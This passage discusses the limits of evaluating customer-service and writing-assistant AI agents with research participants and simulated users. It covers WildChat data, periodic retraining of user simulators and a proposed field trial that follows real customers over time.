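The people in all these experiments were research participants. Those who played airline customers had no real flight booked, and in the 50 tasks used to test the new prompt, they used emotional language in only 1.3% of messages. Someone who has just lost a real booking may well be angrier. The writers in the assistant study received ten dollars for finishing, whether or not the assistant helped them. Customers of a deployed agent can lose money, complain or leave, and they may learn over many visits how to get what they want from it.

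The chats in WildChat are closer to ordinary use, because people wrote them for their own purposes. But they record how people responded to older assistants, and people will respond differently to a new assistant that behaves differently. Suh and colleagues suggest collecting new human conversations from time to time and retraining the simulator on them. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly in simulation, then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

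None of the experiments above followed people after the game or conversation ended. A field trial could randomly assign customers to agents trained with different simulators, then record whether their problems stayed solved, whether they complained, and whether they came back.
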